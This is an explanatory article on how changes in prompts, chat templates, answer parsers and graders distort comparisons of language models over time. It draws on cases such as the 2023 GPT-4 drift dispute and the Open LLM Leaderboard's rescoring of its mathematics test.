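# Comparing AI models over time when prompts and interfaces change

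## What a comparison over time holds fixed

Evaluators track the progress of language models by giving successive models the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and comparing the scores. This method assumes that the test stays the same while the model changes. But a newer model may interpret an old prompt differently, phrase its answer in a way the old scoring code does not recognise, or have an interface that no longer accepts the old request. Any of these can change the score even when ability is the same.

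Natural Questions, a benchmark of queries that people typed into Google, asks how many episodes there are in Dragon Ball Z. The reference answer is 291. *RE-Adapt* (2024), a paper on adapting language models, quotes a reply from Llama-3, a chat model from Meta. The reply gives 291 episodes for the original Japanese version in a full sentence, then adds that the count varies by version and country. This is correct, but it scores zero under exact match, a rule that requires the same string as the reference. An older model that replied with only the number would get full marks. Over a few thousand such items, the newer model would score lower because of how it phrases its answers, even if they are just as accurate.

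A 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse was partly about this kind of wrapping, which still affects newer models' results. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest, extracting the answers more reliably raised one Claude Opus run's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

### From task to score

In an ordinary test run, the task is the Dragon Ball Z question together with its reference answer. The evaluator puts the question into a prompt, the text the model will receive, which usually adds an instruction such as "Give only the final answer" and may show worked examples first (a few-shot prompt). Evaluators use different prompts for the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four public codebases for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and no two use the same template. One asks the model to think step by step, and another asks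 only for the final option. Their default temperatures, which set how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, range from 0 to 1.

The prompt then goes to the provider's server in an API request, which also specifies the model and its settings. These include a limit on output length and, for many recent models, the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On the server, a chat template turns the list of messages into the single sequence of tokens (word pieces) that the model reads. One bad setting can affect a score more than everything else combined. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and changed only the length limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every reply, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

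The model returns text. Code called a parser extracts the answer, here 291, and a grader decides whether it is right. The grader may be a string comparison, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Verma also ran three plausible parsers over the same set of Qwen3-8B replies, and the scores were 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The lowest-scoring parser had picked up intermediate results from the working in some replies.

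The benchmark score is the share of items that the grader marks correct. Tasks in which the model acts over many steps, such as editing files or searching the web, also involve a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and manages its context. Many sources call it a scaffold.

Everything in this chain except the model and the tasks is the protocol: prompt, settings, interface, harness, parser and grader.

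### Why one prompt can set two different tests

Many older protocols were developed for base models, which simply continue a text. If a base model is given five questions, each followed by a bare answer, and then a sixth question, it will most likely continue with another bare answer. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in use as a move from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want". Old prompts did not always work on chat models. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a suite of few-shot tests, chat models tended to reply at length and to miss the required format even after examples and an explicit instruction.

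A reasoning model writes out working before it answers, and its API often lets the caller set how much it writes. But models without a reasoning mode, or with the mode switched off, also write out some working without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*) asked 29 models for only the final answer, without any working. On GSM8K, the models still gave long replies to 43% of the questions on average, and individual models ranged from none to all.

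The extra text often contained steps toward the answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long replies were right 38.0% of the time. When the researchers instead began the answer for the model and stopped the model within 16 tokens, accuracy on the same questions was 17.7%. The same instruction therefore tested unaided recall and mental arithmetic in some models and written working in others, and no repair to the parser would make the two tests equivalent.

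A benchmark measures a model's behaviour, which is what it does under a given prompt, but people mostly quote the results as a measure of its capability, which is what it can do under some suitable prompt.

### Four scores and the differences between them

S(m, p) is the score of model m under protocol p. For a test with a parser, it is the share of items on which the answer parsed from the model's reply equals the reference answer. Song, An and colleagues (2026) define their scores in much the same way in *CreditAudit* and conclude that capability is "not a protocol-free constant".

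An evaluator with a new model and an old test can either replicate the old protocol strictly or adapt it. Strict replication runs the new model under the unchanged protocol and yields S(new, old p). Adaptation changes the protocol so that it still tests the intended ability in the newer model, and yields S(new, new p). Neither replication nor adaptation is neutral. Giving a model the prompt format it was trained on can change the difficulty of the task, while withholding that format puts the model at a disadvantage (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*).

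A crossed comparison avoids having to choose in advance, by running both models under both protocols. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented scores (% correct) | Old protocol | New protocol | Effect of the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| New model | 52 | 81 | +29 |
| Change from old model to new | −8 | +17 | |

Three differences in the table could each pass for "the improvement":

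- Change under the old protocol: S(new, old p) − S(old, old p) = 52 − 60 = −8.
- Change under the new protocol: S(new, new p) − S(old, new p) = 81 − 64 = +17.
- Mixed change: S(new, new p) − S(old, old p) = 81 − 60 = +21.

The mixed change is what a reader gets by setting a new model's freshly measured score beside an old model's published one. To see what it contains, add and subtract S(old, new p):

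S(new, new p) − S(old, old p) = [S(new, new p) − S(old, new p)] + [S(old, new p) − S(old, old p)]

Of the 21-point gain, 17 points are the difference between the two models under the new protocol. The other 4 points are the protocol's effect on the old model, which would have gained them even if no successor had been built.

The interaction is the change under the new protocol minus the change under the old one, here 17 − (−8) = 25. It also equals the effect of switching protocols on the new model minus the effect on the old model, 29 − 4. If the interaction were zero, both protocols would give the same change and the choice between them would hardly matter. Because it is 25, how much better the new model is depends on the protocol, and no single figure can describe it.

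*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compares how well five OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic under four prompts. Two of the models were snapshots (dated, fixed versions) of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March and June 2023. Between these snapshots, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% under a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the same instruction included two worked examples, an interaction of 13.7 points. A developer who added the examples while moving from the March snapshot to the June one would have seen accuracy rise by 0.7 points and concluded that little had changed.

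The sample may be a poor measure of ability. Only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than every model in the table. Accuracy on this sample mostly reflects how often a model mislabels non-toxic comments as toxic, which the prompt's wording could easily change.

Biderman and colleagues report a wider gap on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One protocol compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, and the other lists the options and compares the probabilities of their letters. Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 9.9 points with answer texts and by 46.5 with letters. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with answer texts but only 25.9% with letters, which is about chance for four options. The letter protocol was therefore partly testing whether a model could connect a letter to an option.

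An evaluator also cannot measure the protocol's effect once and subtract it from every model's score, because the effect varies between models. Verma compared two ways of scoring MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and found gaps of 56, 12.6 and 1.6 points on models from three families.

A crossed table can show that an interaction exists but not what causes it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment on misleading hints in which 154 of 400 responses were scored as correct without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong one, which looks like a large effect. Only reading the outputs revealed that every response marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had requested and the parser had kept as part of the answer. With the marker deleted, all 800 responses were correct. The apparent effect arose because the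 models added the marker more often when given a wrong hint. In a comparison of two model generations, the same kind of formatting difference would look like a decline in ability.

Often one of the four scores is missing. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search product whose prompts passed 100% of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 also passed 100%. The mixed change, from the old model with the old prompts to GPT-4.1 with the new ones, is therefore zero. The paper gives no score for GPT-4-32k with the rewritten prompts, so the change under the new prompts is unknown, though it cannot be negative because GPT-4.1 passed every test. The company got the working product it needed, but the results are weak evidence about which model is better, especially since the company had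 tuned the original prompts and tests on the older one.

Noise also matters more for these differences than for single scores. If the four scores have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of one score. Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. This spread was no wider than the one it saw when repeating a single implementation. An evaluator who had run each setting once might have mistaken noise for a protocol effect.

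### Three questions a comparison can answer

A company with a working product wants to know whether its existing prompt still works. The change in results under the old protocol shows this, so strict replication is the right policy. A correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure here because the company's software would fail on it too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls such tests regression evals and says their pass rate should be near 100%, so that any drop signals a fault.

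Someone choosing between models needs to know whether one beats the other under the same conditions. The relevant difference is S(new, p) − S(old, p), with the same p for both. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) states that, for agents, fixing the harness and varying the model isolates the model's effect, and the reverse isolates the tooling's. The result holds for the harness tested, but it can differ under another if model and harness interact. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested two small models on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 with two. Reporting only the mean of the two results would give Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hide the reversal.

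Li and Ni therefore propose that evaluators decide how to handle each setting before looking at the data. Under their rule, evaluators average over settings that are interchangeable and that nobody names when quoting the result, such as the order of the answer options. If people do name a setting when quoting the result, such as the number of examples, evaluators report the result for each value separately and name a winner only if the same model wins at every value.

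The third question is whether the best achievable performance has risen. The answer is the maximum of S(new, p) over all workable protocols minus the maximum of S(old, p), and the two maxima may well come from different protocols. If the old protocol suits the old model best and the new protocol suits the new model best, the mixed change is the right answer to this question.

It is hard to find the highest score a model can reach. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, an agent benchmark, and then 95% after the company fixed faults in the tasks and grading and used a less restrictive harness. A fair comparison requires the same effort for the older model, because otherwise the difference in scores reflects the difference in effort. Epoch AI recommends using a standardised harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the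 frontier. It warns that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

In the toxicity data of Ma and colleagues, whether GPT-3.5 Turbo improved between its March and June snapshots depended on the prompt. For a developer committed to the plain instruction, the June snapshot was 9.6 points worse. When both snapshots received two worked examples, the June one was 4.1 points better. Both did best with a longer prompt that explained what counts as toxic, and with that prompt the June snapshot was 1.3 points better.

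## Answer formats and parsers

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The preprint *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) set off headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on identical prompts, and the June snapshot did far worse on two of the tests. Between March and June, the share of replies that worked as programs fell from 52% to 10%, and accuracy on questions such as whether 17077 is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

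The programming test used 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises and an automatic judge. The prompt asked for only the code. Chen and colleagues submitted each reply to the judge unchanged and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. In June, GPT-4 put code fences around its programs, with three backticks and the word "python" before the code and three backticks after it. Chat interfaces use these fences to display code in a separate box, but the fences are not valid Python, so a correct program submitted with them fails.

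The first version of the paper named the fences as a possible cause. For the revised version, the researchers removed the non-code text and tested the programs again.

| Replies accepted by LeetCode (%) | As returned | Non-code text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4, June | 10 | 70 |
| Change in GPT-4 | −42 | +18 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2 | 48 |
| Change in GPT-3.5 | −20 | +2 |

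This is a crossed comparison in which only the parser differs. The interaction for GPT-4 is 60 points, which is how much the choice of parser changes the measured difference between the two snapshots. The table rules out that GPT-4 had lost most of its programming ability. It is weaker evidence that the June snapshot was better at programming, because the rise from 52% to 70% is nine problems out of 50, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 10 points if the two results are independent.

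The prime-number test had a different fault, which no parser could fix. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes. They excluded numbers with factors below 30 so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit, for example. The March GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction.

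Suppose a model answers "prime" to a fraction q of the questions, whatever the number is. Its accuracy is q on primes, 1 − q on composites and 50% on an even mix. If q falls from 0.976 in March to 0.024 in June, accuracy on primes falls exactly as published, even though the model was no better at telling primes from composites in March.

Chen and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that the model had stopped reasoning step by step as their prompt asked. The average reply shrank from 821 characters in March to fewer than 4 in June, just enough for a bare "No". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but doubted that it mattered. In the March replies they read, the model listed a number's possible divisors and then asserted that none divided it, without doing the divisions. They conceded that the line between carrying out the procedure and pretending to is unclear.

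The revised paper added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell 33 points, from 84% to 51%, compared with a 95-point drop in the first version. The 84% is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all the snapshots were equally bad, but the choice of composites may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. The March snapshot could have easily identified many of the even numbers as composite and still guessed on the harder numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor used.

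Narayanan and Kapoor argued that capability and behaviour change at different speeds. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which the developer does not repeat for each update. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, can bring out or suppress a capability, and developers do it regularly. Two snapshots of one model should therefore have similar capabilities, though their behaviour may differ a lot. This expectation is reasonable for snapshots three months apart, but not for a successor with its own pre-training. The critique also wrongly stated that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code was correct. Even the first version of their paper counted a program only if LeetCode's judge accepted it.

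The reply to the critique is that the prompt had asked for code only, an instruction GPT-4 followed in March and ignored in June. Chen and colleagues still called this change problematic after their own rescoring had shown that the code was no worse. A developer whose software ran the replies directly would have seen it break. Vishal Misra, a Columbia computer scientist who had built on GPT, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that "the behavior changes without you knowing", and then the whole application misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this too, and wrote that it is little comfort to users that a capability still exists if they need new prompts to reach it. The 42-point fall is therefore the right figure for a developer who runs the replies directly, while the 18-point rise is the better guide to whether GPT-4 could still program.

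A format failure can also exaggerate progress. In the revised paper, GPT-4's score as a question-answering agent rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the agent software could not parse the March snapshot's text-based tool calls.

### How parsers fail

A code fence is easy to remove because it marks where the code starts and stops. Most answers sit in ordinary prose, so a parser needs a rule for finding them. Many rules rely on position, which works until a model changes the order of its reply. In March 2023, when asked whether a number was prime, GPT-3.5 tended to open with "No", work through the steps and then conclude that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues treated the opening "No" as its answer. By June it gave its reasoning first, and its score on the all-prime test rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Some of that rise may therefore come from the change in order.

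Taking the last answer has the opposite weakness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to write their chosen letter on a line of its own, but its scorer scanned the whole reply and took the last option it found. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of those options instead. On one test this gave a fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points, because the rule penalised only wordy replies. The researchers had written up the gain before they found the fault, and they then withdrew the result.

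Verma compared three parsers for numeric answers on the same Qwen3-8B replies, and the one that took the last number in the reply did best. It beat a parser that took the number after a special marker, because some replies put the final value elsewhere. But it would do badly on a model that often ends its replies with a check or a remark about another quantity.

Number formats vary between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a parser for MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. The parser treats every full stop as a decimal point. A German writer may write 1.500 for fifteen hundred, which the parser would read as one and a half. The parser also returns nothing if the reply lacks a fixed phrase before the answer. The researchers instead took the last number in the reply as the answer. They found that this worked better in practice, but noted that it is easy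 to construct cases where it fails.

To credit a correct reply, a grader must find the answer and then recognise it as correct. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured failures at each step separately for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, and scored the replies with regular expressions (text patterns) and standard matching rules. They compared these scores with the verdicts of a large language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

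On multiple-choice questions, pattern-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 4B's score by 3.2 points, the 8B model's by 7.0, the 14B's by 19.3 and the 32B's by 23.8. Almost all of the loss for the two largest occurred because the parser found the final answer but the comparison rejected it. These scores understate the difference between the 4B and 32B models by about 20 points. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the smallest Qwen-3 model lost 20.8 points. In the ranking of all 36 models, Qwen-3 32B fell by about 18 places and Gemma-3 4B, which lost nothing, rose by 6. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European model, describes a similar reversal on MMLU. Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B when a regular expression extracted the answers, but lost to it when humans or a language model graded them.

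Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, 29.0 of them to extraction failures. An evaluator who monitors only the share of replies that the parser can read would catch this problem but miss the one in Qwen-3.

Truncated output is a different problem because the reply may not contain an answer. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 tokens in every reply, and the model scored 8.4%. Any answers the parser marked correct must have come from unfinished reasoning. An old length limit can therefore sharply lower the score of a newer model that reasons before it answers, and the only remedy is to rerun the model with a higher limit. Raising the limit stops helping past a certain point. With thinking off, an increase from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed 7 of 1,319 answers and corrected none.

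### Rescoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest rescoring exercise of this kind concerned the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face ran and has since archived. Its mathematics test had 1,324 hard competition problems. The prompt showed five worked examples, and a model had to end its response as they did, with "Final answer is", the answer, and then "I hope it is correct."

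Some strong models did very badly. In July 2024 a forum user, invalid-access, noticed that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored 2.72 (*What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, 2024). Another user, SandInTheDunes, asked the leaderboard's staff to correct a similar result for a Qwen model (*Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). The staff declined, replying that the model had given good answers in the wrong format. They said they expected a good model to follow the examples in its prompt, because users need this when they want data in a particular format. They added that requiring this exposed models that had overfitted to one format.

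This defence is partly right, since copying a format from examples is a useful skill. But the leaderboard presented the result as a mathematics score, and it already had a separate test of instruction following. A reader could not tell from a score of 2.72 whether the model was bad at mathematics or had left out "I hope it is correct." By October 2024 the staff were telling ChuckMcSneed, in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, that they might loosen the format to focus on "true mathematical capabilities".

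They did so in February 2025. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the old parser and grader with a new program, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models that users had submitted. The old system had failed at three stages:

- It could not find answers that lacked the set phrase, including those in the "boxed" notation that mathematicians' typesetting software uses to frame a result.
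- It could not convert some answers into mathematical objects. These included intervals, matrices and "100%".
- It could not see that some expressions were equal. It rejected "k = 1" where the reference was 1, and 7 × √(1/2) where the reference was 7 × √0.5.

On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, mostly because they usually box their answers. On the two algebra subsets, where answers are often sets or matrices, the average gains were 8.27 and 6.93 points, and a few models gained nearly 90 points. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models now lead. In the overall ranking, which combined several benchmarks, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose 200 places or more.

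Because the gains were so uneven, adding the average gain to every old score would not have corrected the scores. Hugging Face does not report how many wrong answers the new program accepts, although a more tolerant grader can make this kind of error. For example, Math-Verify treats 0.333333 as equal to 1/3, which is sensible for most purposes but wrong for a problem that asks for an exact value.

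Newer models still have this problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, the 2026 linguistics contest, the scorer compared answers with the reference by position, so one missing line could lose a model the credit for the whole row. Better parsing raised GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, about as much as it raised Claude Opus, and the organisers found that it never lowered a score. Models whose output was already clean gained nothing, so GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus moved up relative to them, while the gap between the two hardly changed. Thirty-three teams tried having their models reason in writing, but none of the top six kept it, partly because the extra text made the answers harder to extract.

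### Counting unparsed answers

Even a good parser fails to extract an answer from some replies, and evaluators disagree about how to score them. Suppose a test has n items, of which c are marked correct, w are marked wrong, and the rest yield no answer. Strict scoring counts the unparsed replies as wrong and gives c/n. The alternative drops them and gives c/(c + w). The strict score equals the other score multiplied by the parse rate, (c + w)/n, so a fall in the parse rate lowers the strict score even if accuracy on the parsed replies stays the same.

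In an invented example with 200 items, an old model has 140 correct answers, 40 wrong and 20 unparsed. Its successor has 146 correct, 14 wrong and 40 unparsed. Under strict scoring, the successor improves from 70% to 73%. If the evaluator drops the unparsed replies, it improves from 77.8% to 91.3%. Neither comparison is reliable, because strict scoring assumes that every unparsed reply was wrong, and dropping them assumes that they were correct as often as the parsed ones. The second assumption is doubtful if the parser fails mostly on long replies to hard questions. If the parsed replies are scored correctly, the true result lies between c/n and (c + u)/n, where c is the number of correct answers, u the number of unparsed replies and n the number of items. The range is 70% to 80% for the old model and 73% to 93% for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the counts do not establish that the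 successor is better.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, report results under both rules for four lines of open chat models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They tested three successive generations of each line on five benchmarks, with 200 items per benchmark and three prompt templates. From one generation to the next, scores moved up or down by 8.00 points on average when the researchers dropped unparsed replies, and by 8.93 when they counted them as wrong. Although the parse rate averaged 98.6%, counting unparsed replies as wrong therefore added almost a point to the apparent drift. The unparsed replies were concentrated in 8 of the 180 evaluations, all on yes-or-no safety questions. Most of the drift has some other cause, and the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce about 2.2 points.

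The audit uses trust benchmarks (truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and excessive refusal), so it doesn't estimate how fast capability changes. Four of the five benchmarks were also non-standard variants, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters. The high parse rate may also be misleading. One template asked for written reasoning, and the parser took the last option letter in the reply, but the researchers limited every reply to 64 tokens. If the limit cut off a reply mid-reasoning, the parser could still find a letter, but it might not be the one the model would have chosen.

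Papers differ in how they score replies that the parser cannot read. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) excludes them from its exact-match scores, although they made up between 5.4% and 12.4% of replies on MMLU, enough to change a close comparison. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Rescoring that paper's Korean data with improved extraction code hardly changed the rankings by subject. Parser faults therefore do not always distort a ranking, but rescoring was needed to establish that here.

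### Diagnosing a change in score

When a new model scores lower than expected, an evaluator should read the failed transcripts first. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 0 out of 200. Spot checks showed it reasoning its way to correct answers but leaving out the line beginning "ANSWER:", which the scorer required for 167 of the tasks. If the researchers had compared it with a version trained on the task without checking the transcripts first, they would have credited the training with teaching a skill when part of the gain came from learning to write that line.

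It helps to sort the failures by cause: a wrong answer, a right answer that the parser missed, a right answer that the grader rejected, a reply that hit the length limit, or a refusal. Some will be errors in the answer key. The evaluator should read the old model's failures too, because the March GPT-3.5 also gained 24 points once the non-code text was removed. A sample of the passes is also worth reading, since a loose parser can extract a correct answer from a reply that reached a different conclusion.

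The next step is to rescore both models' stored replies with both the old and new parsers. This takes little compute and adds no sampling noise, because the replies stay the same. It is possible only if someone kept the replies, or at least the result for each item. Fan and colleagues had saved only totals, so they could not reanalyse their data item by item, and they have since changed their software to keep the details. The items on which the two parsers disagree are the ones to check by hand. If the old model's lead disappears under a parser that reads both models correctly, the lead was due to format. Replies cut off by the token limit need a new run with a higher limit.

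Rescoring can only detect ability that a reply shows. It settled the programming half of the GPT-4 dispute because the June replies contained working programs. The June replies to the prime-number questions contained only "No", so the critics had to test new numbers.

Many evaluators now use a language model as a judge to read answers that regular expressions miss, and they need to check it like any other parser. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen-3 14B gave the right verdict on 98.6% of MMLU replies, against 88.1% for regular expressions. The smallest Qwen-3 was right on 50.2%, so replacing regular expressions with it would have made the scores less accurate. The same judge should also grade both generations of models.

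A parser can distort a study of prompts in the same way. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) varied the format of its questions to see how much the models' answers changed, and found that the measured effect mostly tracked how many replies its regular expressions could parse.

Results should therefore report format failures separately. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives each model two scores, one for answers inside the required tag and one that also accepts other recognisable forms, and shows what share of replies each rule matched. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) records whether a pattern or a language model read each scored item, and reports how many items remained unscored. Reported this way, the June GPT-4 result would have shown that 10% of replies were accepted as returned and 70% were accepted with the non-code text removed, so 60% contained a correct program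 in the wrong format.

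## Chat templates and few-shot prompts

Rescoring works on replies a model has already written, but the format of a prompt can change the replies themselves. Chat models are designed for a different prompt format from base models.

### One question in two forms

A base model might receive a multiple-choice question like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

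Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A letter is the natural continuation of the prompt. Evaluators usually make a letter even more likely by placing five solved questions in the same layout above the new one.

Developers train chat models on conversations, and the chat template reproduces the layout of those conversations. For a Qwen2.5 model, the same question becomes a single token sequence with three parts:

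1. The system turn has an opening marker, a message with general instructions and a closing marker.
2. The user's turn has an opening marker, the question with its four options and a closing marker.
3. The assistant's turn has only an opening marker. The model writes from there and ends its reply with a closing marker.

These role markers are special tokens, which developers reserve in the model's vocabulary for this purpose. In training, the model learns that a reply to the user follows the assistant marker. If the evaluator keeps the line "Answer:" at the end of the question, two markers now separate that line from the reply.

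Each model family has its own markers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, lists the templates of five models, all different. DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of special role markers. An evaluator who gives every model its native template therefore applies the same rule to each model but sends each one a different text.

Many models also expect a start token at the beginning of the sequence. Some templates include this token and some tokenisers add it, so combining them carelessly results in two start tokens or none. If the caller supplies no system message, the template may insert a default one, such as Qwen2.5's, which describes the model as a helpful assistant. Llama 3.2's template writes the current date into the system turn, so an evaluator who repeats a test a month later sends a slightly different prompt.

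When the caller turns thinking off, Qwen3's template starts the assistant's turn with an empty reasoning section, and the model goes straight to its reply. The template for R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, instead ends with the tag that opens a reasoning section.

Some models use special markers in their output too. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write in a format called harmony, which labels each part of the output as reasoning, a tool call or the final answer. The server that runs the model has to interpret these labels. If it drops them, the parser may receive the reasoning and the answer as a single block of text. The same weights can therefore score differently depending on which company hosts them.

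### Scoring letters or text

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and taking the most likely letter as its answer. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model write a reply and parse the text. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the two methods disagree. The model's most likely next token is "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most likely of the four letters, so the model gets a point under the first method but not the second.

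Letter scoring helps this model, but it can hurt a chat model. Suppose a chat model would almost always reply "The correct answer is B". The token "The" then takes nearly all the first-token probability, and the letters share the rest, with perhaps 0.2% for B and 0.3% for C. Letter scoring therefore picks C. The model would almost never start a reply with either letter, and its training did little to make it rank them correctly.

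Letter scoring also prevents a model from writing out its reasoning. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) used it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.3% and Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, scored 42.1%. Qwen3's main new feature was a reasoning mode, and this protocol could not measure any benefit from it.

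Templates also affect scores based on probabilities. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5 models assigned a higher probability per token to the better response in each of 5,120 pairs. With a plain prompt, the 3B chat model did so for 72.3% of pairs and the 7B chat model for 77.1%. With the chat template, they scored 77.2% and 77.8%, so the gap between the two sizes shrank from 4.7 points to 0.7. The template changed the base models' scores by less than a point. Only the 3B chat model's gain is clearly larger than the sampling error, which was about ±1.2 points for a single score.

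### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA base model were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face traced the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the benchmark creators' code, while the leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, a testing library from the non-profit EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran these two implementations and a third, from Stanford's HELM, on the same models.

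| MMLU score (%) | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI library |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code and trailed it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's. The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, and HELM let the model generate text and checked for the right letter. EleutherAI's library compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the option's text. It computed the log-probability of an answer by adding up those of its tokens:

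log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …

Each term is zero or negative, so a longer answer tends to get a lower total, unless the evaluator divides by the number of tokens.

The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models tested, even though one scored probabilities and the other scored text. This is probably because the five solved questions in the prompt lead a base model to continue with a letter. The two methods could differ much more for a chat model that ignores the examples and starts to explain. The weakest models did better under EleutherAI's rule, scoring about a third when the option's text counted too, compared with close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to pick a letter.

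The prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. In addition, a user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported that a tokenisation fault in the leaderboard's version of the library lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average.

EleutherAI's contributors changed their code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard. Hugging Face had considered using letter scoring, which gave the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. But it worried that restricting a model to four letters gives weak models too much help, and noted that closed APIs do not always provide the probabilities it needs.

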